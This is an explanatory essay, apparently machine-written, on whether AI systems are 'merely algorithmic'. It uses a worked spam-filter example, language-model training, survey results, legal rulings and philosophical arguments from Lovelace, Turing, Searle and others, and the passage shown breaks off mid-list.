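# Is AI merely algorithmic? Learned parameters, and the chain of humans who design algorithms that design algorithms

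## The argument, and the parts of a learning system

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or answering a question in ordinary language. For several decades programmers built these systems mostly by writing rules. Most of today's AI systems are built by machine learning instead, in which programmers write a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's output fits a body of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known products of this method.

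People disagree about how much the change of method matters. One widespread view is that it hardly matters, because somebody still wrote the procedure. An essay in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a professional society for computing, stated this view almost in full. It said that AI algorithms can be very smart but are "still just algorithms conceived and implemented by humans", with the limitations, bugs and faulty data of other software. Its example was Google Translate, which turned the Russian for "Natasha loves Alex" into "Alex loves Natasha" because it went by word order, as in English, while Russian shows who loves whom by the ending of a name. The essay dates from about 2017 (it mentions the translation service DeepL as a new site) and the example has aged, but the argument does not depend on it.

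The same thought appears in more elementary sources. Perlego's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a textbook chapter for beginners, says that computers "simply do what we ask of them, nothing more". Exclusive IT's *There is no AI* (2025), a company blog post, equates AI with the if-else statement, which makes a program do one thing when a condition holds and another when it does not. The steps of the argument are as follows.

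1. Every AI system is an algorithm that a computer runs.
2. People wrote that algorithm, or they wrote the program that produced it, or the program that produced that program, and so on.
3. Nothing comes out of the machine that people did not put in.
4. So machine learning is conventional programming at one or more removes.
5. People err, so what they design can be no more reliable than they are.

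Premises 1 and 2 concern where a system comes from. Almost nobody who builds such systems would deny them, if "algorithm" means any procedure that a machine can carry out step by step. The word is not used here in the older sense that John Q (2018) describes in *Algorithms*, a formal procedure for finding a verifiable solution to a mathematical problem. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, someone can grant that people stand at the start of every chain and still deny that a trained system is programming at a distance, because some of what is in the system may have come from elsewhere. Premise 5 needs the further assumption that reliability cannot increase between the designer and the product. The ACM essayist makes a weaker claim, that the results are "only as good as the learning data". On that view the data limits reliability, not the designer, and a careless designer may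 have excellent data.

It is hard to say how many people believe premise 3. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems, the kind that produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, 33.3% at least somewhat disagreed, and the remaining quarter took neither side. But what humans "tell" a chatbot could mean the code its programmers wrote or the request a user just typed, and respondents who read it the second way could agree without holding any view about programming.

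### One spam filter, built twice

A spam filter is small enough to show every part of a learning system. Suppose first that a programmer reads some spam, notices how often the word "lottery" comes up, and types: if the message contains "lottery", block it. This is a *hand-written rule*, a decision rule that a person formulated and typed into a program. The programmer chose the word, the condition and the action, and can give a reason for each. If the filter blocks a newspaper article about lottery winners, the programmer made the mistake and fixes it by typing another line, perhaps an exception for senders in the address book. All five premises fit this filter rather well.

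For the second version the programmer does not decide which words count as signs of spam. The program has a numbered list of words, with "lottery" as word 1. For any message, *x*₁ is 1 if word 1 occurs in it and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other words. Each word has a weight, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and the filter has one more number, the bias *b*, which counts for every message whatever its words. The program adds these up into a score:

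*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

and turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The result *p* is the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive score gives a value near 1, and a large negative score gives a value near 0. The programmer sets a threshold, say 0.9, and the filter blocks any message with a *p* above it.

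This arrangement of multiplications and additions is the *architecture*. The weights and the bias are the *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Training also requires an *objective*, a quantity to raise or lower. Here the objective is a penalty for wrong estimates, equal to −ln *p* when the message is spam and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not, so a confident mistake gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. Builders may have to settle other questions before they can choose an objective. Caltech's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* gives fairness as an example. Builders can program a model to have the same error rate for men and women, but they must first choose one definition of fairness, because no system can satisfy all of them.

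The last part to write is the *training algorithm*, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in response to data. For this architecture and this objective, a little calculus gives a short learning rule. Let *y* be the label of a message, 1 for spam and 0 for honest mail, and let *η* be the step size. After each message the program makes these changes:

*b* ← *b* + *η*(*y* − *p*)

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *η*(*y* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

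In words, the program subtracts its estimate from the correct answer, multiplies the difference by the step size, and adds the result to the bias and to the weight of every word that the message contained. Words that were absent keep their weights, because for them *x*ᵢ is 0. (A person typed this rule, though programs can also discover learning rules.)

Suppose all the weights and the bias start at zero, and the step size is 1. Practitioners mostly use much smaller steps, but 1 keeps the arithmetic easy. The first message is spam and contains "lottery" (word 1) but no other word on the list. Its score is 0, so the estimate is 0.5. The label is 1, which is 0.5 higher than the estimate, so the weight of "lottery" and the bias each rise by 0.5. If the same message arrives again, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the estimate is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The penalty for the message has fallen from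 0.69 to 0.31.

| Number | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and bias | 0 | The programmer typed it |
| Step size | 1 | The programmer typed it |
| Blocking threshold | 0.9 | The programmer typed it |
| Label of the message | 1 | Someone read the message and marked it as spam |
| Weight of "lottery" after the update | 0.5 | The learning rule computed it from the message and its label |
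| Bias after the update | 0.5 | The learning rule computed it from the message and its label |

A defender of the argument will correctly answer that the programmer typed the learning rule, a person supplied the label, and 0.5 follows from the two by arithmetic. But suppose the same message had been labeled 0 because it came from a club that runs an honest lottery. The difference is then −0.5, the weight and the bias both fall to −0.5, and the estimate for the message drops to 0.27. "Lottery" now counts as a sign of honest mail instead of spam. The programmer's code is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell by reading it which of the two filters is running.

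The filter that learned from spam next receives a legitimate message that contains only word 2, "meeting". Because the bias is already 0.5, the estimate for this message is 0.62, which is too high. The weight of "meeting" falls to −0.62 and the bias to −0.12. Because the two messages share a bias, the estimate for the lottery message also falls, from 0.73 to 0.59, although the new message had nothing to do with lotteries. A person can still check every figure by hand when there are only two messages. With a hundred thousand messages and a list of twenty thousand words, the rule is just as simple, but the programmer has no practical way to find the final weights except to run the program.

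The *trained model* is the architecture together with the parameters that training produced, and it is the only part that runs when new mail arrives. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* calls the training algorithm the "trainer" and the trained model the "predictor", and calls the two together an algorithm. That usage is common, and it makes the sceptical argument more persuasive. The claim that people wrote the algorithm is plainly true of the trainer but only partly true of the predictor, because people wrote its architecture but the data determined its weights. In practice, according to Yue, a researcher quoted by Caltech, it is "very difficult to control what patterns the AI will pick up on".

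British judges recently had to decide whether the origin of the weights makes a legal difference. In the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a company sought a patent on a system that recommends music, video or text likely to stir feelings similar to those that another file stirs. The system uses an artificial neural network, which applies weights, biases and a further function to numbers in successive layers; the logistic spam filter is about the smallest network of this sort, with a single layer. Patent law excludes "programs for computers … as such". As SCC Online's *Inside Landmark UK Supreme Court Ruling* reports, the company argued that a network on an ordinary computer contains no program, because training generated its weights and biases and no human programmer wrote them. The court disagreed. A program, it held,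 is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data, and a neural network is such a set. (The company won its appeal anyway, because the claimed method also needs hardware, and the case went back to the patent office for the remaining tests.)

The ruling supports premise 1 about as firmly as a court can, but it gives little support to premise 4. The judges had to decide whether a trained network is a "program" under a patent statute, and for that purpose it made no difference who or what had set the weights. The statute did not require them to decide whether training is another way of programming, so that the trained network contains only what people put there.

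### From the filter to a language model

The systems behind ChatGPT are large language models, which work on the same scheme as the spam filter but with much bigger parts. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment on how people see chatbots, includes a script explaining that programmers hard-coded earlier chatbots to follow strict rules, whereas a language model computes a probability for every word that might come next. This is the same contrast as between the two filters, although the model's units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The architecture is a neural network with many layers. GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, had 175 billion parameters (cited in *Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the right answer is the token that comes next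 in the text. Suppose a sentence about a favourite place to go in summer continues with "beach", and the model gave "beach" a probability of 0.2 and "office" a probability of 0.1. The same subtraction as in the filter gives differences of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "beach" and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for "office". A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty. The training algorithm moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process with more text.

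*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, calls this stage pre-training and distinguishes it from post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. In post-training, people may write sample answers for the model to imitate or rate answers the model has produced. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code or checking a calculation against a known result. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is now to increase a reward, rather than to reduce an error as in pre-training. People who rate answers also contribute differently, because they judge the model's text instead of writing text for it to imitate.

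People choose the architecture, the texts, the objectives and the instructions for the raters, and they can forecast some of the outcome. *Words as Difference Makers* notes that a language model's prediction error depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. Engineers can therefore estimate a larger model's overall error before they build it, although the estimate does not give them the value of any one parameter.

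The finished product also contains a fair amount of ordinary programming. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against confusing the training objective with the system that people use. "It predicts the next token" accurately describes how a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) learns. A chatbot adds a method for picking one token from the list of probabilities, and often tools such as a search engine. Much of this is code written by people.

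### What Americans think a chatbot does

Most people do not picture AI this way. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They released the full data, and Punya Mishra, an education researcher, examined the answers about how AI works in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). When asked what a chatbot does to answer a question, 45% of respondents said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

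Each of the three wrong answers implies that the reply either existed before anyone asked or was written by a person. For the 72% who chose one of them, premise 3 is close to a plain description of the machine, since in their view it outputs what somebody put in. The database answer has some basis, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. But the model still composes the reply token by token, and can include statements that appear on none of the pages the search returned.

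The respondents did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write. The most accurate answer, that they read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39%. A third believed that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, which would mean applying the method of the first spam filter to a whole language. Another 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions, which is partly true of post-training but not of the far larger body of text that comes before it. The survey is more than a year old, and many more people may have used a chatbot since. This may not have changed the results much, because regular users did no better than the rest. Of the regular users, 27% knew that the system predicts words, and 44% chose the database answer.

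The sceptical argument does not depend on this confusion. Someone can know exactly how a language model picks its next token and still hold all five premises, on the grounds that people wrote both the training algorithm and the text. The essayist in Communications of the ACM knew that Google Translate used statistics rather than a stock of finished translations, and still thought it was just an algorithm.

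## What "algorithmic" means and what "merely" adds

"Algorithm" has two common meanings, and the claim that AI is just an algorithm is much easier to defend under one than the other. The word "just" adds a second claim, which needs its own defence.

### Two senses of "algorithm"

The wide sense comes from logic. In the 1920s and 1930s, logicians wanted to know which mathematical questions a person could settle by rote, so they had to define working by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an "effective" or mechanical method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, which give the desired result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person must be able to carry them out with only paper and pencil, and doing so must take no insight or ingenuity.

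The last condition is vague, and in 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing found an exact replacement. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape divided into squares. Its next step depends only on the symbols in front of it and which of a finite number of internal states it is in. He modelled it on the clerks, then called computers, who did long calculations by hand for governments and businesses. The claim that such a machine can calculate whatever an effective method can calculate is now called the Church-Turing thesis, named also after the American logician Alonzo Church, who had independently proposed an equivalent definition a few months earlier. The evidence for it is strong. Logicians have tried many other ways of defining mechanical calculation, some of which look nothing like Turing's, and all pick out the same class of functions, according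 to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

Turing also showed that one universal machine can do the work of any of his other machines by following a description of it stored on its tape. Almost every modern computer works this way. So a digital computer does everything by following exact instructions that need no judgement, which is all that the wide sense of "algorithm" requires. This sense drops the condition about the desired result, so it includes a program that runs for ever or produces something nobody wanted.

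Students of programming learn the narrow sense of "algorithmic". InformIT's extract from *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard textbook by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, begins with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 544 and 119, we divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder, 68. Then we divide 119 by 68, which leaves 51, then 68 by 51, which leaves 17, then 51 by 17, which leaves nothing. The answer is the last divisor, 17.

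Knuth can prove that this works. Each step divides *m* by *n*, so that *m* = *qn* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder. Any number that divides both *m* and *n* also divides *r*, and any number that divides both *n* and *r* also divides *m*. Replacing the pair (*m*, *n*) with (*n*, *r*) therefore does not change their common divisors. The remainder gets smaller every time and cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must stop.

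Knuth lists five features of an algorithm. It ends after a finite number of steps, each step is precisely defined, it has zero or more inputs, it has one or more outputs that stand in a specified relation to the inputs, and its operations are basic enough to do with pencil and paper. (If a procedure has the other features but may never end, he calls it a "computational method".) Knuth does not require a proof of correctness, but the specified relation gives the programmer something to prove. In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a procedure that someone wrote to solve a stated problem, with reason to believe that it does.

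The trained spam filter meets most of Knuth's conditions. It does a fixed number of multiplications and additions on numbers of limited length, and stops. The difficult condition is the specified relation between input and output. If that relation is just whatever the formula gives for these weights, the filter can never be wrong. Its users want *p* to be high when the message is spam and low when it is not, and nobody can derive this from the weights. Mathematicians can, however, prove a relation for the training algorithm. For a filter this simple, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the average penalty on the training messages approaches the lowest value that any weights could give. The training algorithm is therefore an algorithm in both senses, while the trained filter is one only in the wide sense.

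### Hard cases

A lookup table stores an answer for every possible input, and the program only has to find the right row. It is an algorithm in the wide sense, and in the narrow sense too if whoever filled in the table had grounds for each entry, as with a printed table of square roots. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an enormous lookup table, now known as Blockhead, for which researchers had worked out a good reply to anything a questioner might type. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most philosophers think Blockhead would not be intelligent however well it talked, because of how it arrives at its replies. But a program that worked out its replies by reasoning would also be an algorithm in the wide sense, so the word "algorithm" doesn't distinguish the two.

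Random numbers raise a separate problem, because a chatbot usually picks its next token by a weighted draw that favors likelier tokens. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* quotes a textbook by the logician George Boolos and others, on which the instructions of an effective procedure "should require no external sources of information". A program that takes its random numbers from electrical noise breaks this rule. Most programs instead use a starting value to calculate numbers that only look random, so every step is still mechanical. Randomness doesn't rule out a correctness argument either. The Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers, for instance, makes random checks, each of which misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so twenty independent checks have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing it. Someone could likewise prove that a chatbot's sampler draws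 each token with the probability that the model assigned to it, but this wouldn't prove that the chatbot's answer is true.

Weather simulations are partly algorithmic in the narrow sense. The program divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates in short time steps how air, heat and moisture move between them. Meteorologists can state the equations, and mathematicians can often show how closely the calculation follows them. But some of the formulas, such as those for clouds, are rough approximations that people tuned until the output matched observations. No one can prove that it will rain on Thursday, so forecasters rely on how well earlier forecasts turned out.

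In a modern chess program, a trained network typically looks at a position and returns a number for how good it is. Knuth points out that there is an algorithm for deciding whether White can always win, but that it would take so long that nobody will ever see the answer. That procedure is an algorithm in the narrow sense. The trained network beats every human player when a good search program uses it, but it is not an algorithm in that sense, because the only reason to trust its numbers is that programs relying on them win. The search program does have a proof that it can skip large numbers of moves and still reach the same verdict as if it had examined them all to the same depth.

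Suppose, finally, that someone recorded every neuron and connection in a human brain, which nobody can do at present, and wrote a program to calculate each neuron's activity from moment to moment. This program would be an algorithm in the wide sense because a computer runs it. It would hardly be one in the narrow sense, since its author need not know how the brain solves any problem. It also would not follow that the brain itself is an algorithm. The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate by rote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some claims about physics or the mind that now go by its name are only very distantly related to it. Still, the simulation might answer every question as the original person would. Some philosophers would deny that it thinks, but they need a reason besides its being an algorithm.

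Premise 1, that every AI system is an algorithm that a computer runs, is therefore true in the wide sense, though in that sense it would be true of anything a digital computer could ever do. It is false of most trained models in the narrow sense, which requires that somebody understood the problem, worked out a solution and typed it in. The sceptical argument is persuasive partly because readers accept the premise in the wide sense and then reason as if it were true in the narrow one.

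### Halpern and Bender

Mark Halpern, a programmer who joined IBM in 1957, defends the view that AI is merely algorithmic in *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay from about 2020. He starts from Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the calculating engine Charles Babbage had designed can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Halpern finds two claims in this. A computer can do *only* what people know how to order it to do, and it can do *all* of it. The second claim explains why computers keep producing feats that look like thought, since people keep finding better orders to give.

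On this view the computer contributes only speed and low cost. A person could in principle carry out every step, and the program is human thought preserved for later use. Halpern says that inferring intelligence in a computer from its intelligent output is like supposing that a CD player contains an orchestra. He also answers people who find a system's behaviour surprising. A designer can put so many layers of processing between the input and the final action that other people, and sometimes even the designer, cannot foresee the result. When onlookers then say that the system decided, Halpern replies that it only ran programmed steps faster than anyone could follow.

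This is persuasive for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for most software from the time when Halpern was learning his trade. It is less persuasive for machine learning, which he discusses near the end. He describes a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures, though rather roughly, since he has training adjust whole layers instead of single parameters. He grants that people get useful results from such programs without specifying exactly how to produce them, and that nobody knows which features of a picture the program uses. He answers that investigators will find out one day, and that the program will then be "just more software".

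But Lovelace's phrase was "know how to order", and the builders of the cat program knew how to order the training but not the recognition, which is why they used training. If investigators later work out what the parameters do, they will be explaining something that nobody designed in detail, as physiologists did with the heart. Halpern's position is harder to defend because he defines an algorithm as a complete procedure "for accomplishing some well-defined task", in simple steps. That is close to the narrow sense, and the trained cat recogniser is an algorithm only in the wide one. His conclusion is also narrower than the sceptical argument requires. He denies that computers think or decide, and he holds their programmers and users responsible for what the computers do, but he does not claim that computers are unreliable. He says that they execute algorithms faultlessly, though he adds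 that a designer may have overlooked something important.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI" in the phrase "AI is an algorithm". In her view, "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies and never has. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project to cover several unrelated research problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend films and write text. She argues that grouping these programs under one name is part of a sales pitch, because it suggests that a single flexible thing does all these tasks.

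She is right that the systems have little in common, and this counts against sweeping statements on both sides, including "AI is merely an algorithm". That statement is true of them all only because the wide sense of "algorithm" is so easy to meet. Her further claim that the systems are all separate and purpose-built fits the protein and Go programs better than it fits language models. Millière and Buckner list translation, summarising, programming, text-based games and mathematics among the uses of language models, and the same model can often do several of these.

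Bender's account of chatbots is closer to a "merely" argument. She compares them with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed a small set of rules that swapped "I" and "you" and added stock phrases, so it answered "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that it understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender explains the reaction by the way people understand language. To work out what a writer must have meant, readers imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex even when there is none. She grants that today's models are more complex and that they got their linguistic information from large amounts of text instead of from rules, but she says they still only manipulate linguistic form.

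The explanation of the reflex is convincing, and it is a good reason not to trust the impression that a chatbot understands, but it does not establish that the impression is false. To establish that, Bender would need to show that nothing that only manipulates form can understand. The comparison with ELIZA cannot show this, because the two programs differ in what happens between the question and the answer, which is the very point in dispute. Her case is stronger when she asks for severe testing, and when she suggests that a model may pass a test of "reasoning" without reasoning, a possibility that experiments can at least partly settle.

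### The missing premise

Millière and Buckner have a name for the gap. They call it the *Redescription Fallacy*: a critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes from the description alone that the system cannot have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought, since it is a collection of neurons firing. Set out in full, a valid argument would run like this:

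1. The system is an algorithm.
2. No algorithm can do X.
3. So the system cannot do X.

People who say "merely" usually state the first line and the third, but the argument depends on the second. The second line has to hold for algorithms in the wide sense, because the first line is true of trained models only in that sense. This makes it a very strong claim, since it covers every program that anyone could run, including the simulated brain. In the sceptical argument, X would be containing something that people did not put in, or being more reliable than the people who designed it.

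Some statements with "merely" do imply a limit on what a system can do. If a chatbot merely looked up stored answers, it could not answer a question that was missing from the store. Millière and Buckner suggest treating this possibility as the default hypothesis. Neural networks can memorise a great deal. In one experiment they cite, networks learned the labels for huge numbers of examples even though the experimenters had assigned the labels at random, leaving no pattern to find. A high exam score therefore means little if the questions were in the training text.

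Researchers can test whether a network merely looks up answers by asking for answers it cannot have stored. SCAN, a set of made-up commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, pairs instructions such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions. The network trains on some of the commands and is tested on others, including new combinations of familiar words and sequences longer than any it has seen. The first networks did much worse on the new commands than on the old ones. Later ones reached good or even perfect accuracy, sometimes because researchers had changed the architecture or added training examples. A pure lookup table would have failed on every new command. These results do not prove that the networks understand "jump", and Millière and Buckner do not claim otherwise. They say that answering such questions takes evidence about trained models, not just a general description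 of what such models are.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes a related argument about levels of description. People who say that a language model only predicts the next token could go down a level and say that it only crunches numbers. Hardly anyone does, because engineers optimised the numbers for predicting tokens, which gives the number-crunching a function. By the same reasoning, the model acquires further functions after pre-training, when engineers optimise it again to answer questions and give advice.

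The paper compares this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its maker apparently never changed the basic formula for that purpose, so on this account it remains a water displacer. The paper argues that language models are like Play-Doh. The comparison fits chatbots, but not a base model that has had no post-training. The account derives a system's functions from what people optimise it for, so a sceptic can accept it and still hold that everything in the system came from people.

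Their second argument is a stronger objection to the word "just". Suppose one model is good at questions about baseball in the 1970s and another gives good baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first gives bad instructions for whisking an egg. The reason, as a sceptic would point out, is surely that the first had read about baseball and not about baking. But that explanation depends on what the model learned, which "it just predicts the next token" leaves out.

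Philosophers have tried to supply the missing second line in full generality. The best-known attempt is John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. Chinese speakers outside take his replies for a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. The main reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and any understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that there would then be two systems in one head, and that we learn about only one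 of them by asking the man in English. The dispute is still open. But Searle assumes that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument works, it shows that a program can perform perfectly and understand nothing, so nobody can use it to show that programs perform badly.

The other attempt starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later at greater length, that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true. Since the mathematician can do this for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, they concluded, the mind is not a machine. The usual reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician sees only that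 the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to match human reasoning. Most logicians find the reply decisive. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that mathematical insight goes beyond any fixed set of mechanical rules. A machine could still prove more theorems than any mathematician, with fewer mistakes, and be better at other tasks such as sorting mail.

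### What counts as conventional programming

Premise 4 describes machine learning as conventional programming at one or more removes. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, made an influential attempt to distinguish the two in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). In what he calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions, and with each line picks out one particular program from all the possible ones. In Software 2.0, the program consists of the weights of a neural network, which no human writes. People instead specify what a good program would do, for example with a set of inputs and correct outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's course notes *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), the search stays manageable because it covers only programs that one can vary smoothly, by small changes in the numbers, so that backpropagation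 can indicate which way to change them. According to a passage that Boykis (2017) quotes, the method is useful because, for many real problems, collecting data is much easier than writing the program.

So Karpathy sees parameters as code that an optimiser writes. Both sides can use this view. A sceptic can agree that parameters are code, and add that programmers stopped writing most machine code long ago. They write in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that the processor follows. No programmer typed those instructions, but nobody concludes that the compiler thought of something new. Karpathy makes the same comparison in an extract that Willison (2022) reproduces, where the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network.

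The comparison fails because a compiler has to preserve meaning. Two correct compilers must produce programs that behave the same way wherever the programming language's definition specifies what the source code does. A dataset specifies the answers only for the cases in it, so two networks with several layers can start from different random numbers, fit the same thousand labelled messages equally well, and still classify the next one differently, without either having mistranslated anything. In conventional programming a person formulates the rule that decides new cases, whereas in machine learning a person formulates a procedure and supplies examples, and the rule results from them. Nobody formulates that rule, though it may follow by arithmetic from the code, the data and the starting numbers, as the weight of "lottery" did.

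European lawmakers had to draw a similar line to decide which systems the EU's AI Act covers. Article 3 defines "AI systems" partly by their ability to infer from input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A system does not have to keep learning after its release to count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how to apply the definition, but it is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

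The legal line and Karpathy's fall in different places:

| System | Karpathy's distinction | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks "lottery" because a programmer typed the rule | Software 1.0 | Not AI, if people alone defined its rules |
| Early medical expert system, which draws conclusions from rules that doctors supplied | Software 1.0 | AI, because it infers from encoded knowledge |
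| Spam filter trained on labelled mail | Software 2.0 | AI, and one of the Commission's own examples |
| Language model trained to predict the next token | Software 2.0 | AI |

The second row shows that the Commission considers more than who wrote the rules. Doctors and programmers wrote all the expert system's rules, but the program chains them together to reach conclusions about patients they never considered, and the Commission counts this as inference. The third row is less certain. Elsewhere the Commission excludes from the definition certain systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods", and it names logistic regression among those methods. The trained filter, with its weights and logistic function, is a logistic regression. A lawyer could probably argue that it is AI because it learned from labelled mail, or that it is not AI because the method is so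 simple. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published its objection on 7 February 2025 as *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*.

The AI Act does not contradict the UK Supreme Court, which held that a neural network is a program. A program can be more than a set of rules defined by people alone, and the European definition depends on such programs existing. The meaning of premise 4 therefore depends on what its defender means by conventional programming. If it means any work by people that ends in software, the premise is true but doesn't rule out anything a trained network might do. If it means that people formulated the rules by which the software decides, the premise is true of the "lottery" rule and the expert system but false of the trained filter, whose builders could not have said what weight "meeting" would get.

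## Whether anything comes out of a machine that was not put in

### Lovelace, Turing and Simon

Premise 3, that nothing comes out of the machine that people did not put in, is much older than machine learning. Its usual source, and Halpern's starting point, is Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed but never built. In the last note, Note G, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

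Lovelace wrote this to prevent exaggerated hopes, and she warned in the same place that people who have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. She thought people had to supply the method, but they did not have to know the results beforehand. Her main example was a set of steps for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones. In another note she pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided people knew which operations to order. She also imagined inventing arbitrary laws for series and letting the engine deduce results no one would otherwise have thought of, though she doubted this would be of much use.

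Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He thought it reasonable as a description of the machines she had evidence about. But he argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could learn, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. He then considered two stronger versions of the objection, one of which is that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing asked in return who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from what his teachers taught him.

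The other version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he hastily predicted what they would do and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own mind and the machine deserved no credit for it. Surprise is indeed weak evidence, since an ordinary bug surprises its programmer too. More usefully, Turing explained why people find the objection convincing. They assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, so they see no value in working the consequences out.

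Turing thought the objection looked strangest when applied to machines that learn. He estimated that a program able to pass his test might need about a thousand million binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, writing it would take some sixty people fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teach it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Turing also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules. The rules that change are lesser ones, much as a country passes new laws under the same constitution. In the spam filter, the learning rule stays the same while the weights change.

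A shorter reply grants that computers do only what people program them to do, but rejects the conclusions usually drawn from this. *Can Computers Think?*, a 1977 article in Creative Computing, quotes the reply from "a well-known researcher", usually identified as Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. The researcher calls the claim about computers obvious and true, but says it "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it", because people also think and learn by virtue of a program, the one they are born with, as modified by experience. The article also rejects the inference that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer. That inference assumes that the programmer can foresee the remote results of millions of operations and carry out those operations equally well in his head. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel and the mathematician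 Norbert Wiener argued over similar inferences in 1960. The comparison with biology won't persuade someone who denies that genes are a program, but the point about the programmer doesn't depend on it.

### Four readings, tried on AlphaZero

Both sides in this exchange use "put in" loosely. It can mean at least four things about a result:

- *Entailed*: the result follows by exact steps from the code, the data and the random numbers.
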